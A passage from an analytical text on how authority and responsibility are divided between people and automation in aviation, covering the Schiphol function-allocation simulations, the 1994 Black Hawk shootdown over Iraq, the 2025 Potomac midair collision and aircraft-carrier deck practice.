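| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Twenty of the 25 pairs have at least one mismatch, and the two extreme pairs have eight each. Because of the nesting, only one side monitors in any pair. The crews monitor the controller's work in pairs above the diagonal of zeros, and the controller monitors theirs in pairs below it.

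The number of blocks is only a rough guide to the amount of work. Crews lower the landing gear once per flight, whereas speed control and waypoint selection require frequent actions. One mismatched block may therefore create more monitoring than two others combined.

### How much work the mismatches created

Bhattacharyya describes 52 runs of the Schiphol case, 50 of which covered the 25 pairs, each with and without the request to land first. The total number of ordinary actions across all agents was the same whoever performed them. Giving the crews more authority moved work from the controller to them, and only mismatches increased the total work. In the two extreme pairs, there could be as many monitoring actions as ordinary ones, which doubled the work.

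The work also came in bursts. In one of the mixed pairs, Ijtsma and colleagues found that the controller's load peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run. Heavy monitoring began at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds. A designer who looked only at the average load could miss these bursts.

The researchers also report that an agent's total load, including monitoring, depended more on the allocation of responsibility than on the allocation of authority. This is hard to derive from the rules they describe. Each action and each monitoring action counts as one, so an agent's total is the number of actions that it either performs or answers for. That total stays the same if authority and responsibility are swapped. Suppose the crews perform three blocks and answer for five. They then also watch two, while the controller performs five. If the crews instead perform five and answer for three, the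 controller performs three and watches two. Each side's total is five in both cases.

Ijtsma and colleagues do not explain why responsibility would count for more than authority. The arithmetic supports the more modest conclusion that responsibility matters as much as authority. In the extreme pairs, an analysis of authority alone would miss half the work.

Authority and responsibility are less interchangeable in their effect on information needs. The simulation records a need for information transfer whenever one agent requires a value that another has set, such as a commanded speed. An agent that performs a whole job already has most of the data, but one that only monitors the job has to get the data from another agent. If the controller performs every task and the crews are responsible for all of them, the crews need a constant supply of information. Even without mismatches, the need for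 information was greatest when air and ground shared the tasks about equally, because they then had to coordinate their actions.

The last two runs tested a deliberately bad allocation. Bhattacharyya split up the tasks within each block, so that one agent might calculate the distance to the runway and another wait for the result before starting the descent. Every task also had a mismatch. Together, these changes greatly increased the need for information, and some exchanges would have had to follow each other quickly. The simulation assumed instant communication, so it could show where a delay might matter but not its effects.

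### Mismatches as a safety measure

A designer may create a mismatch on purpose, because a second party who watches the work can notice an error and step in. Bhattacharyya treats this as useful redundancy but points out that the watcher has to keep watching, because they cannot know when the other party will fail. To monitor effectively, the watcher needs the same information as the other party, or its equivalent, and the decision to intervene may be difficult and urgent. At Überlingen, the Zurich controller's radar was too slow to give him that information in time.

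Bhattacharyya also used a computer to search for allocations instead of testing ones designers had already chosen. The method represents the operation as a network in which each action is a point, weighted by how often an agent performs it. A line connects two actions if one uses a value that the other sets, weighted by how often this happens. Dividing authority between air and ground then means cutting the network in two. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, searches for the cut that produces the least or the most information exchange, including the exchange required for monitoring.

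The search combined two aims, minimizing and maximizing information exchange, with the five allocations of responsibility and six workload rules, such as an equal load on each side. This produced 60 allocations of authority. A designer worried about hacking or lost communications would want little exchange, while one who wants each side to check the other would want a lot. When one side held all the responsibility and there was no limit on workload, minimizing exchange gave that side all the authority too, so no information had to pass between them. Maximizing exchange gave all the authority to the other side, so authority and responsibility were separated on every task. On average, the allocations designed for maximum exchange required nearly three times as much as those designed for minimum exchange.

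The search treated monitoring as valuable because it moved information, and did not test whether the watcher would detect an error. Some of the allocations it produced might also confuse people. In one with equal ordinary workloads, the ground calculated the distance to the runway for the first two aircraft, while the third aircraft calculated its own.

### Kim's measures of an allocation

Mismatches are one of eight aspects of an allocation that Kim (2011), in *Model-based metrics of human-automation function allocation in complex work environments*, set out to measure. The others can reveal problems that a count of mismatches leaves out:

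- **Workload:** how many tasks an agent has at each moment, and whether they exceed what the agent can handle.
- **Coherence:** whether the functions given to an agent belong together.
- **Interruptions:** how often the automation breaks into a pilot's work, for example during a checklist.
- **Limits of the automation:** how long it operates in conditions in which it cannot meet its targets, such as a strong tailwind during a descent.
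- **Adaptation to circumstances:** whether a pilot who is short of time can still work in the way the allocation requires.
- **Stability:** how many of a person's tasks arrive unexpectedly.
- **Performance:** whether the team achieves its aims, measured for instance by flight time or violations of altitude limits.

In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Eric Johnson reported the wider project's results to NASA. Kim and Pritchett were among the contributors. The project tested the measures on a simulated arrival at Los Angeles with one pilot and four degrees of automation. In the most automated version, the controller's instructions go straight into the flight management computer. In the next, the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer. In the mixed version, the pilot sets the vertical targets and the computer manages the lateral route. In the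 mostly manual version, the pilot selects all the targets and the autopilot follows them.

| Allocation | Mismatched functions | Functions held by a single agent | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 67% | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 71% | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 1 | 67% | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 76% | 1.03 |

The second column of figures measures coherence, and the last gives the average number of interruptions while the pilot was carrying out procedures such as checklists. More automation created more mismatches but fewer interruptions, so a designer needs more than one column to choose among these allocations. Johnson acknowledges that the coherence figures also depend on how the analyst divides the work into functions.

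The zero in the last row depends on the project's assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, so that those three functions count as no mismatch. Sommerville and Clancey's group would object that a machine cannot be responsible for anything. If the pilot remains responsible for all three, adding them brings the mismatches to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but even in the mostly manual cockpit the pilot is responsible for work done by a machine. A later journal article, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, proposes taking the measures from realistic simulations with people and from real operations as well as from computer models.

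### Comparing thousands of designs

The Schiphol simulation followed one traffic pattern at a time and counted the work involved, so it could not establish that an allocation was safe under every possible sequence of events. Engineers working with NASA's Ames and Langley research centres addressed that question with model checking, the technique also used to explore how events at Überlingen could have unfolded differently. They considered both aircraft that rely on the ground for separation from other traffic and aircraft that can maintain it themselves.

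The engineers identified six design choices, including who keeps the second kind of aircraft apart from others, how much each party reveals about its planned route, and which aircraft must give way. These choices combine into 20,250 possible designs. With NASA's specialists, the engineers selected 1,620 for full analysis, each with up to four aircraft. They described the components once, with settings that a program could change, and generated the models automatically. They then checked whether aircraft could come too close to each other, first with everything working and then with faults in the equipment.

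Most designs kept the aircraft apart when everything worked. This was guaranteed if all the aircraft relied on the ground, or if the ground controlled either the short-term or the long-term separation of any that did not. But about ten single faults were each enough to cause a loss of separation in more than a thousand designs. A designer who compared the designs only in normal operation would not have found these common weaknesses.

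The engineers also discovered a problem in designs that let a self-separating aircraft ask the ground to take over. The ground accepted the task, but nobody told the other aircraft, which still expected the first one to behave as before. Aircraft could therefore come too close to each other in all of these designs except those that assumed the aircraft would resolve their conflicts. The engineers proposed telling the other aircraft about the request or having the ground account for their expectations. At Überlingen, the controller was also unaware that responsibility had shifted. In the simulated designs, the allocation itself caused the problem, and the engineers could find it before anyone built the system.

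These models describe an enormous number of possible events, but they still represent behaviour with fixed rules. The comparison also did not measure how much work each design would give a controller. It complements the Schiphol study because a design can keep aircraft apart in theory and still require more monitoring than a person can manage.

### What people do with the same allocation

The main limit of the Schiphol study is that its agents act at once, make no mistakes and never depart from their assigned roles. Whenever an agent performs a task for which another is responsible, the other monitors it immediately. Ijtsma and colleagues designed the agents this way so that any problem would come from the allocation and not from a particular pilot or controller. As a result, all 25 pairs flew the aircraft equally well. The study can identify allocations that give someone too much to do,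 but it cannot show what happens when that person falls behind.

The Los Angeles simulation partly did this by giving its pilot a limited capacity. When too many tasks arrived together, the pilot postponed or interrupted those with lower priority. The simulated pilot dropped some of the monitoring work created by mismatches, and also dropped it in a mode meant to represent someone reacting to events without much planning. The researchers had built these rules into the model, so the result is not evidence of how often real pilots stop monitoring. It does show how a check that exists in the allocation could disappear when the crew is busiest.

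Design methods have slowly begun to take more of this into account. Many of those published since 1983 are still qualitative and descriptive, and in 2025 specialists proposed adding simulators and large language models to them. The more recent proposal is to mark the points where an AI system has a choice of action, which the Schiphol model doesn't include because its agents never choose. Neither approach lets a designer predict how a particular controller will share the work with a machine.

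NASA tested this with human controllers in August 2012, in a laboratory at its Ames centre. The controllers worked with automation that could detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft by itself, but they could intervene. Simulated high-altitude traffic reached twice the density of real traffic at the time. In *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013) found that the controllers' styles ranged from passive to active, and that they differed in how much they trusted and used the automation. The controllers still met their goals for safety and capacity, and the researchers judged the arrangement flexible and successful.

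The controllers did the job under that arrangement even though they did not all work in the same way, as perfect agents would have. A designer could therefore see the allocation's room for different habits as a strength. But how much a controller actually monitors then depends partly on the controller, and cannot be read from an allocation table. The analysis was exploratory, and success in a simulation does not show that a passive style would remain safe through years of routine work in which the automation rarely failed.

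An earlier trial also supports the Schiphol study's finding that the rule about responsibility changes how much people have to communicate. Cabrall (2010), in *Aircraft Deconfliction Responsibility Across En Route Sectors in NextGen Separation Assurance*, studied conflicts that one controller detects but that would occur in a colleague's sector. Under one procedure, controllers coordinated much as they do today. Under the other, responsibility extended more freely across the boundary between sectors. Participants preferred the second procedure, and under it they talked to each other less and resolved conflicts faster. Measures of aircraft performance did not differ significantly. Under both procedures, late detection by the automation led to a loss of separation, which neither rule could have prevented.

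People may also change the allocation while they are working. Bhattacharyya reviews trials in which controllers could delegate the task of keeping aircraft apart to the pilots. The pilots generally liked the arrangement, but the controllers reported more work, worried about safety, and preferred to resolve conflicts earlier than the pilots did. When controllers thought a crew was waiting too long, they tended to take the task back.

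## Two helicopter accidents, 1994 and 2025: how assigned duties lapsed in daily practice

Informal changes to assigned duties can last for years, until people who depend on one another no longer know who is doing what. Such changes preceded two accidents involving US Army Black Hawk helicopters. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two Black Hawks over northern Iraq. In January 2025, a Black Hawk and an airliner collided near Washington. In both places, people had adapted the written arrangements to their daily work, and for years this had seemed to go well.

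### Who had to track, identify and warn over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, an international coalition protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq in Operation Provide Comfort. US Air Force fighters patrolled a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and US Army helicopters often flew to a headquarters at Zakhu, near the zone's edge. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked and directed the air traffic.

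On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks flew to Zakhu and then continued towards Irbil, deep inside the zone. Two F-15 fighters arrived about an hour after the helicopters first entered, with orders to check the zone for hostile aircraft before other coalition aircraft went in. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. All 26 people on board died.

Leveson, Allen and Storey trace the 1994 accident from the pilots up to the senior commanders in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. They cite an official who said the investigations had found more than 130 mistakes. The people closest to the event had the following duties.

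| Who | Duty | On 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| AWACS en route controller | Direct aircraft on the way to the zone, then hand them over | Kept the helicopters and thought they were still near the boundary |
| AWACS controller for the no-fly zone | Direct and warn aircraft inside it | Did not know the helicopters were there |
| AWACS surveillance officer | Track and identify unknown aircraft | Labelled the helicopters on radar and later queried their lost symbol with an arrow on a colleague's screen |
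| AWACS senior director | Supervise the controllers | Did not respond to the arrow, which vanished after 60 seconds |
| Command officer on the AWACS | Control combat and enforce the rules for opening fire | Gave the fighters no orders |
| Two experienced "shadow" crew members | Advise the new AWACS crew on local practice | One took a break in the galley, the other read and slept |
| F-15 pilots | Identify aircraft, report unknown ones to the command officer and wait for approval to fire | Misidentified the helicopters and fired without approval |
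| Black Hawk pilots | Switch to the zone's radio frequency and identification code | Stayed on the frequency and code used outside it |

The lead F-15 pilot tried several checks before he fired. His equipment sent a coded radio query, which the Black Hawks answered with the code for friendly aircraft in Turkey instead of the one for the zone. A second type of query produced a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. According to a later Air Force analysis, that query should have worked whatever code the helicopters were using, and nobody has fully explained why it failed.

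He also reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, the crew told him they had nothing on radar at that position. The second time, the en route controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention that it might be friendly. The pilot then flew past the helicopters, compared them with a book of silhouettes and decided that they were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, and none of his training pictures showed these tanks. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

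These checks were less independent than they seemed. Almost everyone involved had told the F-15 pilots that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. The AWACS crew could have corrected the pilots, but the helicopter symbol had disappeared from the crew's screens when mountains blocked the signals, and it did not return until just before the attack.

### How practical drift works

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook gave a four-stage explanation of the shootdown based on practical drift, the slow separation of what people do from what the procedures require.

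It begins when planners write rules for the worst case. They assume that units will depend closely on one another, so they specify in detail what each must do and what the others can count on. In the no-fly zone, for example, fighters had to search the airspace before any other coalition aircraft entered.

On most days, however, the units have little to do with each other. A rule that would matter in an emergency takes time to follow and has no visible benefit, so people start to adjust it. Their adjustments suit the local work and cause no trouble, and newcomers learn them as the normal way of doing the job. Each unit makes its own changes, hears little about the changes elsewhere, and still assumes that the other units follow the original rules.

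Finally, an unusual event makes the units depend on one another again. Each acts as if the others still follow the rules, but they stopped doing so long ago. This can happen without anyone being reckless, and no unit can see the danger by looking only at its own practice.

Several procedures had changed in practice before the 1994 accident in Iraq. Commanders had exempted the Black Hawks from waiting for the fighter search because the helicopters flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The AWACS crews left helicopters with the en route controller, probably because two handovers seemed wasteful for a short trip across the boundary. Briefings had simplified the rules for opening fire, and some pilots no longer knew all the conditions. On 14 April the helicopters went far beyond the boundary, and the fighters needed someone on the AWACS to know where the helicopters were.

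### Where Leveson's explanation differs

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. On her account, each level of an organisation must enforce limits on the level below, such as a ban on firing at friendly aircraft. This requires suitable instructions, an accurate understanding of what is happening, and feedback that shows when that understanding is wrong. The analyst starts with the aircraft and works upwards, asking at each level which limit failed and why. Leveson applies this method, known as STAMP, to the shootdown in a full chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*.

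Leveson and colleagues accept that practice had drifted from procedure, but they see this as only part of the problem, because some of the necessary rules had never existed. The AWACS crews had no written procedure for helicopters inside the zone, so they adapted the one for aeroplanes. The operation's mission had changed in 1991, and a reorganisation then abolished the post that linked the Army and Air Force staffs without creating another channel.

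On paper, the Black Hawk pilots were at fault for staying on the en route frequency. But their commander testified that his staff had presented this as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the F-15s' anti-jamming radios. The F-15 pilots had orders to switch off the anti-jamming mode when talking to certain types of aircraft, but Black Hawks were not on the list. So the helicopter pilots could not have talked to the F-15s even if they had changed frequency as required.

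The two accounts also disagree about why the two AWACS controllers did not coordinate. Snook pointed to a broken computer terminal, which had forced them to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues reply that the en route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. They accept that sitting together might have led to more informal conversation, but not that it necessarily would have. Their objection is convincing about the formal handover, but it does not rule out that a casual remark would have been enough.

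Snook's explanation of the F-15 pilots' haste emphasises trained reflexes and the rarity of combat in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues consider such motives possible but say they cannot be established. The pilots faced charges of negligent homicide, and the explanations they gave a week after the shootdown differed significantly from their first ones.

The two accounts differ most in how they treat the commanders. Snook describes local units drifting from procedure without their superiors seeing it, while Leveson and colleagues ask why the superiors didn't see it. The general in charge regularly flew as a passenger on the helicopters and had the impression that the AWACS was following them well. He was also an active F-16 pilot and saw the helicopters' schedules in F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. In fact, the head of his F-16 squadron had sensibly made a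 special effort to get them because F-16s sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron did not fly such missions and had no schedules. The general was the person best placed to correct this, but he didn't notice it because his own squadron had the schedules.

These explanations lead to different remedies. Someone who blames only drift might try to bring practice back to the written rules. Leveson and colleagues would also check whether the rules conflict and monitor practice, so that commanders could tell when a useful adjustment had become unsafe.

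### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River on a training evaluation. Its crew of three had night vision goggles. American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The two aircraft collided over the river about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard them.

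The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings a year later in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The report describes a helicopter route, Route 4, that ran along the river's east bank and crossed the approach to runway 33, one of the airport's shorter runways. Helicopters on that stretch were allowed to fly no higher than 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach path, and closer if it flew further out over the river. The route had no defined width.

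The Black Hawk was too high, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how wrong their altimeters could be while still within tolerance. Even a crew that kept exactly to 200 feet would have had very little clearance.

### How visual separation moves the duty to a pilot

At Reagan National, controllers normally had to keep a jet and a helicopter at least 1.5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Visual separation replaces these distances with eyesight and sets no minimum. Either the controller watches both aircraft and directs them, or one pilot watches the other aircraft and stays clear of it. When a pilot does this, the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require the controller to:

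1. Tell the pilot the other aircraft's position, direction and type, and its intentions unless they are obvious.
2. Obtain confirmation that the pilot can see it.
3. Instruct the pilot to maintain visual separation, or approve the pilot's own offer to do so.
4. Tell the other crew, if the two aircraft are converging.
5. Warn the pilots if the aircraft appear likely to meet on the radar display.

The pilot now has authority for keeping the two aircraft apart, but the controller still has to inform and warn. In the Schiphol study's terms, this transfer creates monitoring work. The controller has little information for that work, because they cannot tell from "traffic in sight" which lights the pilot is looking at.

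About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33. Reception was poor, and the word "circling" did not reach the crew. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. The helicopter's instructor replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and did not expect it to cross his path.

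The controller did not tell the jet's crew about the helicopter. He later said he had intended to, but had expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached the approach path. The jet's crew could not hear the helicopter's replies, because helicopters and aeroplanes used different frequencies.

Twenty seconds before the collision, with a conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots happened to press the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the essential words of that instruction. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again approved. The jet's TCAS announced traffic but issued no instruction to climb or descend because the jet was too low.

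### Why everyone relied on it

Visual separation kept traffic moving at a crowded airport. A former operations manager said that the tower relied on pilots to provide it "99% of the time" when separating helicopters from aeroplanes. He thought most controllers were uncomfortable providing it themselves because they found it hard to judge a helicopter's position, especially at night.

Helicopter pilots had their own reason to request visual separation. An Army instructor admitted to investigators that he had asked for it before he could see the other aircraft, because he might otherwise have had to wait. He was confident the aircraft was no threat and expected to spot it within 15 or 20 seconds. He supposed that other experienced pilots did the same. In November 2024, FAA auditors noticed something similar in the tower, where a controller on a few occasions told arriving aircraft that a helicopter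 had them in sight before the helicopter's pilot had reported this.

Traffic added to the pressure. The airport's official rate was 36 arrivals an hour in good weather when aircraft landed towards the north. In 2023, the centre that fed traffic to the tower asked to reduce the rate to 32, but the tower's operations manager said that district managers called the request "too political". On the night of the accident, the tower had asked for four miles between arrivals, but nine of the 16 before the collision were closer than that. To make room for departures, controllers often asked crews to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway, as they did with flight 5342.

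Only about 7% of northbound arrivals used runway 33, so a helicopter on Route 4 seldom met one. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below 200 feet would keep them clear. One pilot had flown the route about 200 times and had met runway 33 traffic fewer than ten times. Each time, the tower had told him to wait until the plane landed.

No written procedure required the tower to hold helicopters there, but controllers did so when they thought it necessary. FAA officials said they had never designed the routes to separate helicopters from aeroplanes, and most of the tower's controllers knew this. Only one of four PSA pilots interviewed knew the routes in any detail.

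Each group therefore had a different idea of what kept the aircraft apart. The Army pilots relied on the altitude limit and on the tower to hold them, while the controller relied on the helicopter crew to watch for other aircraft. This resembles the last stage of Snook's account, except that these groups had no detailed common procedure to drift away from. The tower's written procedures made the helicopter controller responsible for separating helicopters from arriving and departing aeroplanes, but never specified how to do this where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33.

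### One controller for aeroplanes and helicopters

The tower's procedures assigned aeroplanes to one controller and helicopters to another. The two positions were normally supposed to be separate from 10:00 to 21:30 on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine them after considering traffic, weather and staffing. On the day of the accident, they were separate for only about 80 minutes. They had been combined since 15:40, five hours before the collision.

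Three qualified controllers were on a break and the supervisor could have called one of them, so staff shortages did not cause this. Some controllers preferred the combined position in light traffic because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague and had a fuller view of the traffic. Others pointed out that it left one person to divide attention between two kinds of traffic, without a second controller watching.

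Ten to 15 minutes before the collision, the controller was handling ten aircraft and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller. Then a helicopter left the area, and he carried on alone. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, including five helicopters, and his radio transmissions had risen from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7.

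Two colleagues could have noticed that the controller needed help. The assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor had been in his position for more than two hours and later recalled that there had been only one helicopter at a time. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate and that a second controller might have given the helicopter a better and earlier warning.

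The conflict alert was also of limited help. It used the same signal for every predicted conflict, urgent or not, and controllers often heard it for aircraft that were already moving apart. In the last 18 minutes it had gone off five times.

### The warnings on record

Investigators found many records of earlier encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport.

| Source | Period | Encounters |
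|---|---|---|
| TCAS traffic advisories recorded on airliners | 2021–2024 | 5,328 |
| TCAS orders to climb or descend recorded on airliners | 2021–2024 | 78 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet in height | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet in height | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 |
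| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 |

The radar figures should be read with care because they include aircraft that passed close to each other under properly applied visual separation. The Army's reporting system contained nothing about the area, hence the zero in the last row, although military flights made up about four-fifths of helicopter traffic on the Washington routes. The Army also did not collect flight data to look for risky operations. Defense Department policy required a programme to do this, but nobody had funded it.

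In 2013, after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Former members of the group could not recall a formal answer, although one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no written record of the proposal or a reply.

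In 2022 the controllers took a more modest step and asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to alert pilots, including one where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. The FAA's chart office refused because its specifications reserved hotspots for hazards on the ground.

The FAA had the widest authority to act. It approved the routes and was supposed to review the chart every year, but could not produce any record of those reviews. It also held the radar data, which nobody routinely combined to look for dangerous places. Its data-sharing programme with the airlines had found some risk further along the river, where TCAS could still issue instructions to climb or descend. Close to the airport, TCAS issued no such instructions and about half the airliners did not record the milder traffic advisories, so the programme gathered less evidence there than elsewhere on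 the river, even though aircraft had the least room there.

The airline and the unions had less information about the risk. PSA did not require its pilots to report traffic advisories, and its own data had not shown an increased risk of collision with helicopters. The pilots' and controllers' unions said the reports they had reviewed had not shown an increased risk either.

### Probable cause and changes

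In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it and not acted on recommendations to reduce the danger. The air traffic system had also relied too heavily on visual separation. The NTSB then listed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's loss of awareness under a heavy workload, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots about altimeter errors. In its public summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB emphasised airspace design, oversight and risk management at the FAA and the Army.

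The FAA made some changes quickly. In February 2025, it cut the airport's good-weather arrival rate to 30 an hour. In March it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 and prohibited use of runway 33 during certain helicopter operations. By January 2026 it had taken the whole of Route 4 off the chart, created a new transition route with a defined width and added cautionary areas. It had also partly introduced a system that schedules arrivals by time, which controllers had trained for years earlier but the FAA had never switched on. A nationwide review of helicopter charts was complete, and the FAA planned to finish the resulting updates by the end of October 2026.

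The NTSB made 50 further recommendations. It asked for limits on how long supervisors work without a break, better training in visual separation, and collision-avoidance equipment that remains useful at lower altitudes. In simulations of the accident, a newer system with a lower altitude limit reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%.

### Does hindsight make the drift look worse than it was?

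Investigators who know how a flight ended can find a departure from procedure almost anywhere in it. Hollnagel objects that the same departures occur on days when nothing goes wrong. Operation Provide Comfort had run for more than three years without an accident. Airlines made 944,179 flights to and from Reagan National in the 39 months up to December 2024, and the controllers' adjustments helped keep that traffic moving.

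The Black Hawk was flying above the altitude limit for its section of Route 4. About half the helicopter flights on that section in the 13 months up to the accident also exceeded the limit at least once, so exceeding it cannot by itself explain the collision. TCAS orders to climb or descend, a familiar measure of risk, were less frequent at the airport than the national average (13.9 against 21.7 per 10,000 flights), perhaps partly because of TCAS's own altitude limit.

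Some of the NTSB's criticisms of individuals are open to this objection. The NTSB concluded that the assistant controller should have watched the traffic instead of writing notes during the last two minutes. Writing notes was a routine part of her job, and she did not know that those two minutes would be different. The NTSB also inferred that the supervisor was probably less alert, partly from his long time on duty and partly from his failure to notice the growing traffic. The second reason is partly circular, because his reduced alertness is meant to explain that failure. Leveson's method has a similar weakness. An analyst who knows the outcome can probably find an inadequate control at every level of an organisation, and the method does not readily show which one mattered most.

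But the case against Route 4 does not depend on hindsight, because controllers who knew the work had identified the exact place years in advance and suggested what to do about it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that the conditions for the accident had been "in place long before" it happened (General Aviation News, 2026). The controllers' proposals are stronger evidence than her statement, since those conditions were also in place on every night without an accident.

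The warnings before the shootdown were less specific. According to later testimony, helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and that the two groups urgently needed a way to talk to each other. A week before the shootdown, commanders held a safety meeting about poor flight discipline and several close calls. These warnings should have prompted a closer look at how fighters and helicopters worked together. But there is no sign that anyone had objected to leaving the helicopters with the en route controller, so it is harder to say that people at the time could have recognised this adjustment as dangerous.

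Some informal practices had protected people. Controllers regularly held helicopters short of runway 33, although no rule required it. An investigator who counted every departure from written procedure as drift would have counted this one too. Even if the FAA had enforced the 200-foot limit, helicopters could still have passed only 75 feet below airliners.

Managers need records of an adjustment from ordinary days, as well as from the day of an accident, to judge it fairly. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the two control positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why. As a result, investigators could not establish why an earlier supervisor had combined the positions on the afternoon of 29 January. The NTSB has asked the FAA to require supervisors to document their reasons again.

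## Aircraft carrier flight decks: authority that moves to whoever sees the problem

The adjustments over Iraq and near Washington developed piecemeal, and nobody had reviewed them as a whole. On a US Navy aircraft carrier, people also depart from the formal rank order every day, but the Navy knows this and trains them for it. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may stop flight operations without asking a superior, and must do so if the situation requires it.

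Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described this practice and tried to explain why carriers had so few accidents. Their work helped establish the idea of the high-reliability organisation, one that does complex, dangerous work at a fast pace and very rarely fails.

### Three academics at sea

The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, were studying an electricity grid, air traffic control and the carriers, three organisations with unusually good records. La Porte, a political scientist, had been a Marine Corps pilot and got the team places on two ships, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Roberts was a psychologist and Rochlin a physicist.

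The researchers followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, under a total of four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt. They watched operations, talked to people of every rank and tried some of the work themselves. One researcher practised arranging aircraft on a model of the deck and jammed it so badly that, on a real ship, an aircraft would have had to go overboard.

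This method suited a job the Navy had only partly written down. Its weakness is that the researchers chose the carriers because they seemed to succeed. They also wrote for a Navy journal and thanked the Navy for hosting them, although they criticised it on some points.

### Rank on paper and on the deck

A carrier has a steep hierarchy and a clear chain of command, and its officers can enforce orders in ways civilian managers cannot. The researchers expected formal orders and salutes, and often saw them. During flight operations, however, people behaved more like colleagues. Events on the deck could move too fast for a sailor to pass a warning up the chain and wait for a decision.

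Planning also depended less on rank than the researchers had expected. To prepare the next day's flights, people from many units argued in person and by telephone about missions, training, maintenance and weapons. Officers resisted demands that would endanger their own unit and made demands of others. A senior officer settled the matter by direct order only when the negotiations reached an impasse, which was rare. Officers also relied on senior enlisted specialists, who often knew far more about a particular task than the officers in charge of it.

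One senior officer described these arrangements as "overlays" on the formal organisation. A man could belong to a squadron, which evaluated his performance, but work for a maintenance unit, and many officers changed roles several times a day. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a 1994 article on two nuclear-powered carriers, likewise reports that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. It also found that the way people reached decisions changed often, depending on factors such as the task's complexity and who was accountable for it.

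### Who can stop a landing

A landing aircraft catches a cable on the deck with a hook under its tail, and an arresting-gear engine below deck brakes the cable. In the 1980s, teams set four of these engines by hand for each aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for a heavier aircraft than the one landing could pull the hook out, and if it was set for a lighter one, the aircraft could roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

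An approaching pilot uses an optical system on the ship to stay on the correct glide path, and must also hold the right speed and line up with the centre of the landing area. A landing signal officer, usually also a pilot, watches from a platform beside the deck. If the aircraft is off the glide path, or the deck is not ready, the officer switches on the wave-off lights. The pilot must then abandon the landing, fly round and try again.

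| Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Glide path, speed and line-up | Correct the approach; obey a wave-off |
| Four arresting-gear teams | The setting of their own engine | Set or correct it |
| Primary Flight Control, in the ship's tower | The settings, which people repeat there | Challenge a wrong setting |
| Landing signal officer | The approach, the deck and the repeated settings | Wave the aircraft off |
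| Any sailor on deck | Hazards nearby | Suspend flight operations |

Up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship might be listening while the teams reported the settings. The talk at first sounded incoherent to the researchers. They later realised that experienced listeners knew what the routine should sound like and, without following every word, reacted almost at once to anything that did not fit.

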